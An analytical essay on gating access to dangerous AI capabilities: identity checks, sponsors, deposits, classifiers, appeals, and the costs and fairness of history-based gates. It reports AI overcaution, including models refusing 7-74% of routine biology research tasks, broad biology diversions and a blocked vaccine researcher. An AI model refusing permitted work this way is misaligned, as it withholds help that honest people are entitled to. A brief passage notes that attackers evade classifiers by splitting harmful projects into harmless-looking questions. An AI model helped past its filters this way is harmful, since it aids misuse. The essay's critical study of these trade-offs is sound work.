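| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black people and people with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None reported |

The choice of product mattered more than the applicant's race. Hedgehog rejected more than half of all participants, while Marmot rejected about one in ten, and its rejection rates did not differ between groups by more than the margin of error. The study could still have missed real differences, because that margin was wide, with only 576 participants in the group with the darkest skin, and three other products came close to the upper limit for that group.

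Dingo's result looks worse when compared with the federal standard for identity checks. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, the standard says that a system should fail to match a genuine person less than 5% of the time, and that no demographic group's error rate should be more than 25% worse than the population's. Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants, at least a third above its overall rate. The comparison is loose because the standard concerns biometric matching, while the GSA study counted rejections for any reason, including blurred photographs and unreadable cards.

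Studies of face matching alone have also found differences by sex and age. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites work that found higher error rates for older African women than for others. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) tested several models on a new set of face images and found that they consistently did worse on female faces. The GSA study found no significant gap between men and women in any of the five products, perhaps because other steps caused many of the rejections.

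The headline rates probably overstate how many honest people an AI company would turn away. Participants weren't told whether they had passed, so nobody retook a bad photograph. If failures were independent, a second attempt would cut Marmot's rate from 10.5% to 1.1%, and even Hedgehog's to 28%. But someone with a worn card or a poor camera will often fail twice. The study left out people who gave up partway, and they may have struggled most.

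Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) noted that these results were preliminary. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* promised full results in 2025, including whether people with newer or more expensive phones were rejected less often.

The study didn't measure how many impostors got through. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, cites more than a million American reports of identity theft and fraud in each of 2022 and 2023. A criminal with a stolen ID still has to match its photograph, but could avoid that step by buying an account that has already passed an identity check. Sellers already advertise such accounts. Companies that rely on identity checks should therefore still look for sudden changes in how someone uses a verified account.

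### Sponsors, deposits and supervised trials

An organisation can vouch for people who have no usage record of their own. Under Anthropic's programme, a company applies once and its administrator chooses which staff get access. For Red Team Access, the company must also confirm that it carries out background checks, controls the devices its testers use and gets permission before each test. These confirmations are much stronger evidence that a tester can be trusted than a year of harmless questions on unrelated subjects.

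A sponsor's checks are reliable only if it has a reason to be careful. Anthropic has already found people exploiting education accounts and security research programmes to create fraudulent accounts. A sponsor that loses its own access when a member misuses a tool will check people more carefully, but it may also refuse anyone unusual. Anthropic imposes a mild version of this shared liability on its developer platform. If an organisation exceeds the number of seats for its tier, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

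Sponsorship helps new employees and people who need a tool only in a crisis, if their employer applied beforehand. It does little for freelancers, hobbyists or people between jobs. A hospital association or public library might vouch for people it doesn't employ, but OpenAI forbids approved organisations to extend Daybreak to outside users. Anthropic allows a narrower arrangement called a managed service, in which an approved firm's staff use Claude on a customer's behalf and hand over only the finished work. The clinic could get its malware analysed this way without anyone there having access.

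A refundable deposit, like the bond that Friedman and Resnick mentioned, works for people with no employer behind them. Suppose that misuse is worth $1,000 to an attacker and that the service catches one case in five. The deposit deters him only if his expected loss exceeds his gain, so it must be more than $5,000. If the service wrongly accuses 1% of honest users, each of them can expect to lose $50, and must also do without $5,000 for as long as the service holds it. (All these figures are invented.)

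When misusing a tool is lucrative, a deposit large enough to deter it would exclude most individuals and many small firms, while a criminal group or a state could treat the deposit as an ordinary expense. Like probation, deposits are better suited to petty abuse such as spam. Neither Daybreak nor the Cyber Verification Program uses deposits, though individuals need a paid plan for both. OpenAI warns that a purchase or a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access.

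A supervised trial requires the user to give up privacy instead. The service gives her limited access, watches closely, and widens the access if nothing goes wrong, much as a credit-builder loan lets a borrower create a record at low risk. In the clinic, the technician might be allowed to submit one suspicious file at a time, with an employee of the company reviewing each answer. After ten such tasks, the company could end the review. Counting tasks instead of days would suit occasional users, who could finish the trial in one busy night.

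Current programmes monitor users but do not gradually widen their access. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this arrangement as more surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. An honest user bound by a confidentiality agreement may have to refuse those terms. A trial would also need early tasks similar enough to the dangerous ones to expose a patient attacker.

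Google already lets newcomers verify or wait for access to some features. According to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*, people who decline an extra check keep their accounts but lose features that are likely to be abused, and may get them later without verifying. Offering both routes is kinder than offering only one, because it helps people who lack documents as well as those in a hurry. But verification needs a mobile device, and the options differ by account, device and region, according to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain services*. Google also doesn't state how long the wait is.

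### Blocking the request instead of the person

A service can also avoid judging people by using a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into categories, to check each exchange and stop those on dangerous topics. Someone who asks for help with a tax form then doesn't have to prove anything, and gets the same answer whether they are new to the service, using a library computer or a borrowed phone, or have had an account for five years.

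AI providers can send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), van de Meer describes a session with Claude Opus 5.5 that switched to the older Opus 4.8 after a classifier flagged it as related to cybersecurity. He was doing IT security work and applied for verified access the same day. OpenAI likewise slows some requests or sends them to another model. Rerouting makes a mistaken flag less harmful because the user still gets help, though from a weaker model.

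Overall error rates for such filters can be very low. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters against questions about weapons of mass destruction and found that they raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, which Anthropic described in 2026, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Those figures cover all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry or biology.

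A filter's mistakes fall on the few people who work in the sensitive field, such as microbiologists. In an invented example, a filter wrongly blocks 500 of a million conversations, or 0.05%. If 5,000 of the million conversations come from people in that field, and all 500 mistakes are among them, the filter wrongly blocks 10% of their conversations, which is 200 times the published rate.

Cybersecurity requests are harder to filter than requests about weapons of mass destruction, because a request that helps a defender find a flaw also helps an attacker find it. Anthropic describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative and acknowledges that they block most cyber work. It is still trying to reduce mistakes on ordinary secure programming. It warns approved members of its programme to expect some wrongful blocks too, but gives no error rate for members on the programme's help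 page. It would be useful to know what share of legitimate security requests the filter stops, measured separately for members and everyone else.

People can also be blocked for words they didn't write. Van de Meer, citing Anthropic, points out that the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user who asks for a summary of a news page about hacking might trigger a classifier without knowing why. This makes the notice to the user more important, because rephrasing her request won't help if the problem is in an attachment.

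Attackers get around request-level blocks by splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking questions or by disguising its purpose. A classifier that sees only one exchange may miss this, but one that also uses the account's earlier requests is again judging the person, not just the request. The same is true of a service that restricts accounts after several flags. In both cases the block is no longer narrow, because a mistaken flag can affect more than the request that caused it.

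The two companies combine the methods. Classifiers block risky requests from everyone, and people whose work this obstructs can apply for an exemption. Only people who want the restricted capability have to show an ID, and they are a much smaller group than all newcomers. The technician is in that group, so she gains least from the arrangement, but a retired person who uses a chatbot twice a month would probably never notice it.

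### What a refused user can find out

Any method will refuse some honest people, and what they can do next depends on what the service tells them. If a Daybreak applicant remains ineligible after the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its programme try again after seven days. It also has one form for people who can't verify their identity and another for people who think it wrongly banned them.

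Users may have to do the work of correcting a company's mistake. OpenAI removed individual Daybreak Blue access from some accounts after fixing a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but the people affected had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of getting their access back.

European law gives people somewhat stronger rights. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that would make the contract exception easier to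 use.

The EU's highest court interpreted the article broadly in December 2023. A German loan applicant, known in the case only as OQ, was refused a loan after the bank received a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies risk scores to an AI company might have duties of its own, even if someone at the AI company formally approved each refusal.

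In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of which of their data was used in such a decision and how, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. The case involved an Austrian mobile operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

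It is uncertain, however, whether Article 22 would cover a chatbot user with a thin record. Losing a chatbot feature is usually less serious than losing a loan, though a security tester who can't work without it could argue otherwise. Human review may also achieve little. A reviewer can correct a wrongly recorded violation, but if an account contains only two interactions, the reviewer will have no more evidence than the model had. The user's right to put her side is more useful, because she can supply an employer's letter or a public record of her work.

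The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on complaints. An online platform that suspends someone for illegal content or for breaking its terms must give its reasons and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. It can't decide complaints by software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, but that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

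These complaint rules apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so they fit Discord's open communities better than a private conversation with a chatbot. Small companies are largely exempt. The rules are also written for cases where the platform accuses the user of something. A newcomer in a default tier has broken no rule, so they may have weaker grounds for complaint than someone suspended for abuse.

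The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025. It covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated context or to harmful treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Restricting chatbot features because of chatbot use stays within one context, so a newcomer would have to argue that the restriction was disproportionate because she had done nothing wrong. The company could reply that withholding one dangerous tool was a modest precaution.

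A service that refused people because of their shopping or social media posts would be more likely to fall under the ban. But a fixed rule such as "300 interactions in 90 days" may fall outside it, because simple rules written by people generally don't count as AI systems.

### How publicity sped up Google's correction

An appeal helps little if nobody reads it in time. On 28 November 2026 the programmer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he said Google's coding tool Antigravity had demanded an ID check, and that the ban arrived while he was trying to complete it. The notice accused him instead of having an account that seemed to belong to a group created to break Google's rules, possibly by a bot.

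Millions of people saw the post. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised that the company would fix the problem, and Dunnagan got his account back within a day. Google then admitted that its automated systems for detecting hijacked or abusive accounts had made a mistake, but denied that his use of its AI products had caused it.

Dunnagan attributed the ban to starting a trial after leaving the account unused for a long time, according to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026). The parts of Google's statement that appear in the news coverage don't mention inactivity. If he was right, a gap in use can make an honest owner's return look like fraud, even when the account is several years old.

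The penalty was also far wider than the suspicion required. A disabled Google account can cut a person off from email, photographs and the password resets for other services. Google says it normally warns people who misuse its AI tools, then blocks only the tool concerned, which is how a narrow block should work. Its fraud systems did not limit the penalty in that way in this case. Another developer complained the same weekend that a frozen payments account had stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings.

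Starting on 1 December, Google responded by letting more people lift their own suspensions with a code sent by text message. This should help many users without an audience. But the check is weak because attackers can fake phone verification cheaply, and CyberScoop's *Here’s what Google is (and isn’t) planning with SMS account verification* had earlier reported that Google was phasing out text codes for ordinary two-step logins. The check also leaves out people who borrow a phone or have changed their number.

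TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) noted that most people in Dunnagan's position have to rely on the ordinary support process. The coverage gives no figures on how much longer they wait, and one case can't show it. Google could find out by comparing how quickly it reverses mistaken suspensions that attract public attention with how quickly it reverses the rest.

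## Whether the safety gain justifies the exclusion

Every gate refuses some honest people, so a company has to decide whether the harm it prevents is worth those refusals. The argument for a gate that rewards long, regular and heavy use has five premises:

1. The capability can cause serious harm.
2. An account's history separates dangerous users from honest ones.
3. The gate prevents harm, and does not merely move it to another service or a later date.
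4. Honest people lose less from the gate than potential victims gain.
5. No measure that excludes fewer honest people protects potential victims as well.

The argument fails if any of these is false. If the fourth is false, the company should leave the capability open, and if only the fifth is false, it should protect the capability in another way.

### Objections and replies

Companies often restrict more than the dangerous part of a subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a more precise filter later cut these diversions by about 85%, which means the company came to consider most of the diverted questions safe. Anthropic defends the original filter by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that refining the filter first would have delayed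 the model for everyone by weeks or months. That is a good reason for a broad restriction only while the company works on a narrower one.

Little direct evidence supports the second premise. A defender of the gate can reply that even a weak signal helps if it stops a larger share of attackers than of honest people. But a company may have better signals. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which retells a New York Times report, describes researchers who hid their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they meant harm. Concealment is stronger evidence of harmful intent than a short history of use, though an honest scientist in a country Anthropic doesn't serve might also hide her location.

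An attacker refused by one service may find another that helps. In *RefusalBench*, a test of 19 models on identical biology prompts in May 2026, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. However, the strongest models may have no substitute. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that models anyone can download have tended to trail the best ones by about eight months. Restricting access to the best models could therefore give defenders some months to fix software flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

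Honest people held back by a gate lose nothing if they never want the restricted capability, and most of them may never want it. The fourth premise may therefore be stronger than the large number of people a gate can hold back makes it look. The break-even calculation below depends heavily on how many of them do want the capability.

As for the fifth premise, identity checks, sponsors and narrower filters are all open to newcomers. The best reply is that these methods also make mistakes, and that a history check, unlike some identity checks, doesn't require a passport. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, models refused 7% to 74% of routine research tasks and 1% to 62% of tasks that experts had written to imitate threats. A service could accept either an ID or a long history, but attackers could then use whichever was easier for them.

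### How much harm the gate must prevent

Suppose that a service has a million accounts, 200 of which belong to attackers, and that its gate holds back 40% of honest users and 80% of attackers. (These figures are invented.) The gate then holds back 399,920 honest people and 160 attackers, or about 2,500 honest people for each attacker. If half of those attackers wait for the gate to open or go elsewhere, the gate stops only 80, and the ratio rises to about 5,000 to one.

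If each honest person loses $20 on average, the total loss is about $8 million. The harm that each attacker would have to do for the gate to be worthwhile is:

break-even harm = (honest people held back × average loss) / attackers actually stopped

This gives $50,000, or $100,000 if half the attackers bypass the gate. Both figures are averages that include failed attempts, so an attacker who would do $10 million of damage but succeeds only one time in 100 counts as $100,000.

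| Change to the example | Break-even harm per attacker | If half get round the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 2,000 attackers instead of 200 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 attackers instead of 200 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Gate holds back 10% of honest users | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| Gate holds back 50% of attackers | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Average loss of $124.50 | $311,000 | $622,000 |

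The number of attackers matters a great deal, and a company can only estimate it.

The last row uses a figure from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500, chosen at random. From the answers, they estimated that the median user would want about $11 and the average user $124.50. The average is much higher because some people value chatbots highly, and 12% turned down even $500. By July 2026 individual valuations had fallen slightly, according to Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*

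The survey put a price on losing every chatbot for a month, whereas a gate withholds one capability on one service, possibly for much longer, so we can't use the survey to judge whether $20 is right. It does give the gate some support, because regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. The people a history gate holds back may therefore have less to lose on average, although this isn't true of someone who needs the capability in an emergency.

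The history gate still admits 40 attackers, along with 599,880 honest people. Refusing those honest people as well would cost another $12 million, which would be worthwhile if each of the 40 attackers would do more than $300,000 of harm. Of the three options in this example, the company should therefore leave the capability open if the expected harm per attacker is below $50,000, use the gate if it is between $50,000 and $300,000, and close the capability to everyone if it is higher. If half the attackers go elsewhere, the limits double to $100,000 and $600,000.

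### Who bears the loss, and for how long

An average loss of $20 across 400,000 people could mean that each loses $20, or that the 20,000 who want the capability lose $400 each and the rest lose nothing. The total is the same, but the 20,000 have a stronger complaint. The gate mostly protects people other than the users it holds back, and nobody compensates those users.

The loss also depends on how long users wait. The heavy user in the earlier example needed ten days to complete 299 clean interactions, and the occasional user needed 60 weeks. If being held back costs a user $20 a month, the heavy user loses about $7 and the occasional user about $276. If everyone held back had to wait 60 weeks, the break-even harm would be about $690,000 per attacker.

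The same person can also be excluded repeatedly. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a popular hiring algorithm can underrate the same applicant at one employer after another, whereas human employers tend to make different mistakes. If every AI company adopted a similar check on usage history, someone who used each service only occasionally could fail every check.

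### When excluding someone makes others less safe

The calculation so far leaves out harm to people other than those excluded. When the technician at the small clinic can't analyse malicious software, her patients may suffer too. Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, describes small and rural healthcare organisations as among the most vulnerable parts of America's critical infrastructure. Volunteers also maintain most open-source software, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, and a flaw that one of them misses can affect everyone who uses the program.

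A few such people can change the result. Suppose one in 10,000 of the honest people held back would have used the capability to prevent $500,000 of harm to others. Holding back those 40 people raises the total cost of the gate from $8 million to $28 million. The break-even harm rises to $175,000 per attacker, or $350,000 if half the attackers get round the gate.

Excluding a developer can put others at risk, as happened at Microsoft, although the company was checking identity and not usage history. Microsoft required makers of Windows drivers to verify themselves with a government ID and suspended accounts that hadn't. It's FOSS's *Microsoft Locked Out VeraCrypt, WireGuard, and Windscribe from Pushing Windows Updates* reports that the suspensions hit three security projects. If one of them had discovered a serious flaw while suspended, it might have been unable to send Windows users a fix.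 According to the same article, Windscribe said its account had been verified for more than eight years. TechSpot's *VeraCrypt, WireGuard among projects disrupted Microsoft account suspensions* reports that Windscribe had been trying to resolve the problem for over a month when a Microsoft executive said a solution should come soon.

Small organisations may lose less than this suggests. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), security experts said most companies can find plenty of flaws with ordinary models and should concentrate on basic precautions. Aisle, an AI security company, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the widely used program Curl, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview found one. But if the checks covered ordinary models too, small organisations would lose this alternative. Many smaller companies also lack the staff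 and money to act on what they find.

### Three capabilities compared

If a biological weapons attack would do $10 billion of damage and one attacker in 10,000 would succeed (both figures are invented), the expected harm is $1 million per attacker. This is well above the range in which a history gate is the best option, because the gate would still admit 40 attackers. It would be better to close the capability to everyone and make exceptions for people with a proven need. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly recommends that models refuse the most dangerous biology requests for everyone, answer others only for verified researchers, and always answer harmless ones.

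The exceptions matter because refusals can slow work against disease. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* gives the account of a scientist responding to the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine, who found that ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help while DeepSeek helped design parts of the vaccine. This is only one person's account, but it shows how switching services can reduce both the harm a refusal does and the safety it gains. The scientist lost less by switching, and an attacker might be able to switch just as easily.

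Security testing is the closest case. A criminal who would do $2 million of damage and succeeds one time in ten has an expected damage of $200,000, which is within the range where the gate does better than both alternatives. But once we include the 40 defenders, the gate is worthwhile only if few attackers go elsewhere.

R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that attackers already have good substitutes. It cites a test in which all eight cheap, downloadable models detected a flaw that had helped make Mythos famous. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Aisle, which sells security tools, ran the test and gave the models the relevant code. Finding the right code in a large program is a separate, often harder task. Restricting access is easier to justify when people want to write working attacks with the strongest models than when they want to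 check their own code with ordinary ones.

**Adult content.** Here the gate is meant to stop teenagers, who are far more common than attackers. If 100,000 of a million accounts belong to teenagers and the gate is as accurate as before, it holds back 360,000 adults and 80,000 teenagers, or 4.5 adults per teenager. If being held back costs each adult $20, the gate needs to prevent $90 of harm per teenager held back, or $180 if half of those teenagers go elsewhere. People disagree about whether the harm is that large, but in this case the gate can be worthwhile without preventing a disaster.

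Usage history is also better evidence of age than of intentions. The alternative is to check everyone's age directly, but Techdirt reports that 438 security and privacy researchers from 32 countries signed an open letter warning that laws requiring age verification threaten privacy and are easy to get round. Estimating age from usage spares most adults an ID check, but the service has to study their behaviour to do it, and adults it misjudges may still have to show ID.

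### Why a gate cannot be fair in every sense

We might want a gate to make mistakes equally often in every group, or we might want its decisions to be equally reliable for every group. These standards can conflict. For example, suppose a service has two groups of 1,000 users, and its gate holds back 80% of the dangerous users and 10% of the honest users in each.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
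| Dangerous users held back | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Honest users held back | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Dangerous share of those held back | 47% | 14% |

The error rates are equal, but a refusal is much weaker evidence of danger in the second group. The service could make refusals equally reliable by refusing only 18 honest people in that group, because 16 of the 34 people refused would then be dangerous, which is also 47%. But an honest person would then have a 10% chance of being refused in the first group and a 1.8% chance in the second. A gate that refuses some honest people can't equalise both its error rates and the reliability of its refusals when the groups contain different shares of dangerous people.

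A service that relies on usage history alone can't give heavy and occasional users the same wait and also require the same amount of evidence from both, even if the two groups are equally honest. If it grants everyone access after ten days without a violation, the heavy user will have about 300 interactions on record and the occasional user only seven. Someone who breaks the rules in 10% of interactions has almost no chance of completing 300 without a violation, but a 48% chance of completing seven. An attacker could therefore pass more easily by using the account less.

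### Which trade-offs people accept

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on mortgages, jobs, health insurance and prison sentences. When participants had to choose between correct results and avoiding favouritism, most chose correct results, from 68% for jobs to 80% for prison sentences. When they had to choose between avoiding favouritism and preventing tampering with the system, 67% chose to prevent tampering for mortgages, but 51% chose to avoid favouritism for jobs.

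These answers suggest that many people will accept some unfairness for a system that works better, and that the amount they accept varies with the decision at stake. But the survey didn't cover access to AI or preventing misuse. In the question about correct results, the favoured group was brunettes, which may have made the unfairness seem less serious than a real disadvantage would.

Participants also preferred people to make these decisions. For mortgages, 72.5% found human decisions acceptable, compared with 46.2% for automated ones. One participant noted that young adults, immigrants and gig workers "may simply not have long traditional credit history".

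### Whether it is wrong to judge someone by statistics

In the invented example, the people held back are six times as likely to be attackers as the people admitted, but 99.96% of those held back are honest. On one view, refusing an honest person is only a harm to weigh against the harm prevented. On another, it can also wrong her, because the company treats her according to what other people with similar records have done.

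Cen and Raghavan defend a version of the second view. Every rule based on data fits some people badly, and the decision-maker usually can't tell which. They argue that the decision-maker therefore shouldn't assume the rule fits a given person, and should take more care to rule out a mistake when the decision could harm her more. They ask how far the rule considers her circumstances, how uncertain its prediction remains, and how serious the harm would be. They consider some generalisations tolerable, such as a landlord's ban on pets.

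More information can reduce the uncertainty about a newcomer, but nobody can know what she will decide to do next year. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. However much information the prediction used, the remaining uncertainty would be too great to justify the harm.

A defender of statistical judgement can reply that nobody can predict conduct without generalising. Even someone's own clean record is reassuring only because people with clean records usually continue to behave well. Withholding a dangerous tool from someone also differs from punishing them. We require every driver to have a licence, although most would try to drive safely without one, and few people take the requirement as an accusation.

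The comparison with driving supports restricting access, but not on the basis of history alone. A learner can take a driving test, but a newcomer can't produce a year of past use, so her strongest complaint is that she has no way to show she is an exception. This is a minor problem if she loses an optional feature, but a serious one if she can't protect her patients. Cen and Raghavan's examples mostly concern harm to the person being judged, while an AI company must also consider the people a dangerous user could hurt. That may justify refusing her at first, but not ignoring better evidence when she offers it.

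### The case for tiered access

Many proposals for tiered access would allow this kind of evidence. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers based on what a system can do, how independently it acts, where people use it and how safe it has proved. Independent bodies would set the tiers instead of the companies. Anyone could use the least capable systems, even anonymously. More capable ones would require registration and proof of identity, and the most capable would be open only to vetted organisations and purposes. Newcomers could therefore get ordinary help without any check, an advantage over requiring a history of use for everything.

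Two earlier proposals draw on the checks that banks make on their customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends such checks so that companies can give scientists such as virologists capabilities that would otherwise be too dangerous to offer, and can withdraw access from people who misuse it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also suggests vetting users' identity and trustworthiness, and notes that banks may examine a customer's past transactions. Such a review could consider a user's history alongside other evidence.

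The best argument for a gate is that it may give some users access to something that would otherwise be closed to everyone. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, observes that if a company asks for verification only when it would otherwise have refused a request, honest users gain an option and lose nothing. The same is true of a gate based on past use. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an immunology student who has used ChatGPT since GPT-3.5 complains that restrictions affect half of their work. A gate that trusted long use might help this student without taking anything from newcomers. But the company would still have to explain why it gave newcomers no other way to qualify, and it might restrict more capabilities once it could exempt its regular customers.

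Wybitul proposes instead to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require suitable proof for each, such as an ID for moderate risks and a biosafety certificate for high ones. He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user, and estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He concedes that some countries don't issue the necessary certificates, and suggests manual approval for researchers there, who would otherwise be arbitrarily excluded under this system too.

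Unequal access between countries is already a problem in cybersecurity. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned in June that most of the world was excluded from the strongest tools, and that governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cyber defence.

Ee and Kraprayoon support temporarily restricting powerful models, but they also want governments and companies to bring useful tools to the defenders who need them most. They call this *differential access*, which means shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. They would prioritize services whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and electricity, and security firms that protect many customers at once. A history gate can instead put a water company last because it has never used a chatbot.

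They also warn that access alone won't protect a hospital that has nobody to supervise the tool, and suggest sending engineers to work with such organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Project Kaleidoscope* proposes regional hubs that could get early access to defensive models and use them on behalf of local groups. With that kind of help, the clinic could be protected before an attack, and its technician would not need to qualify for access on the night it happens.
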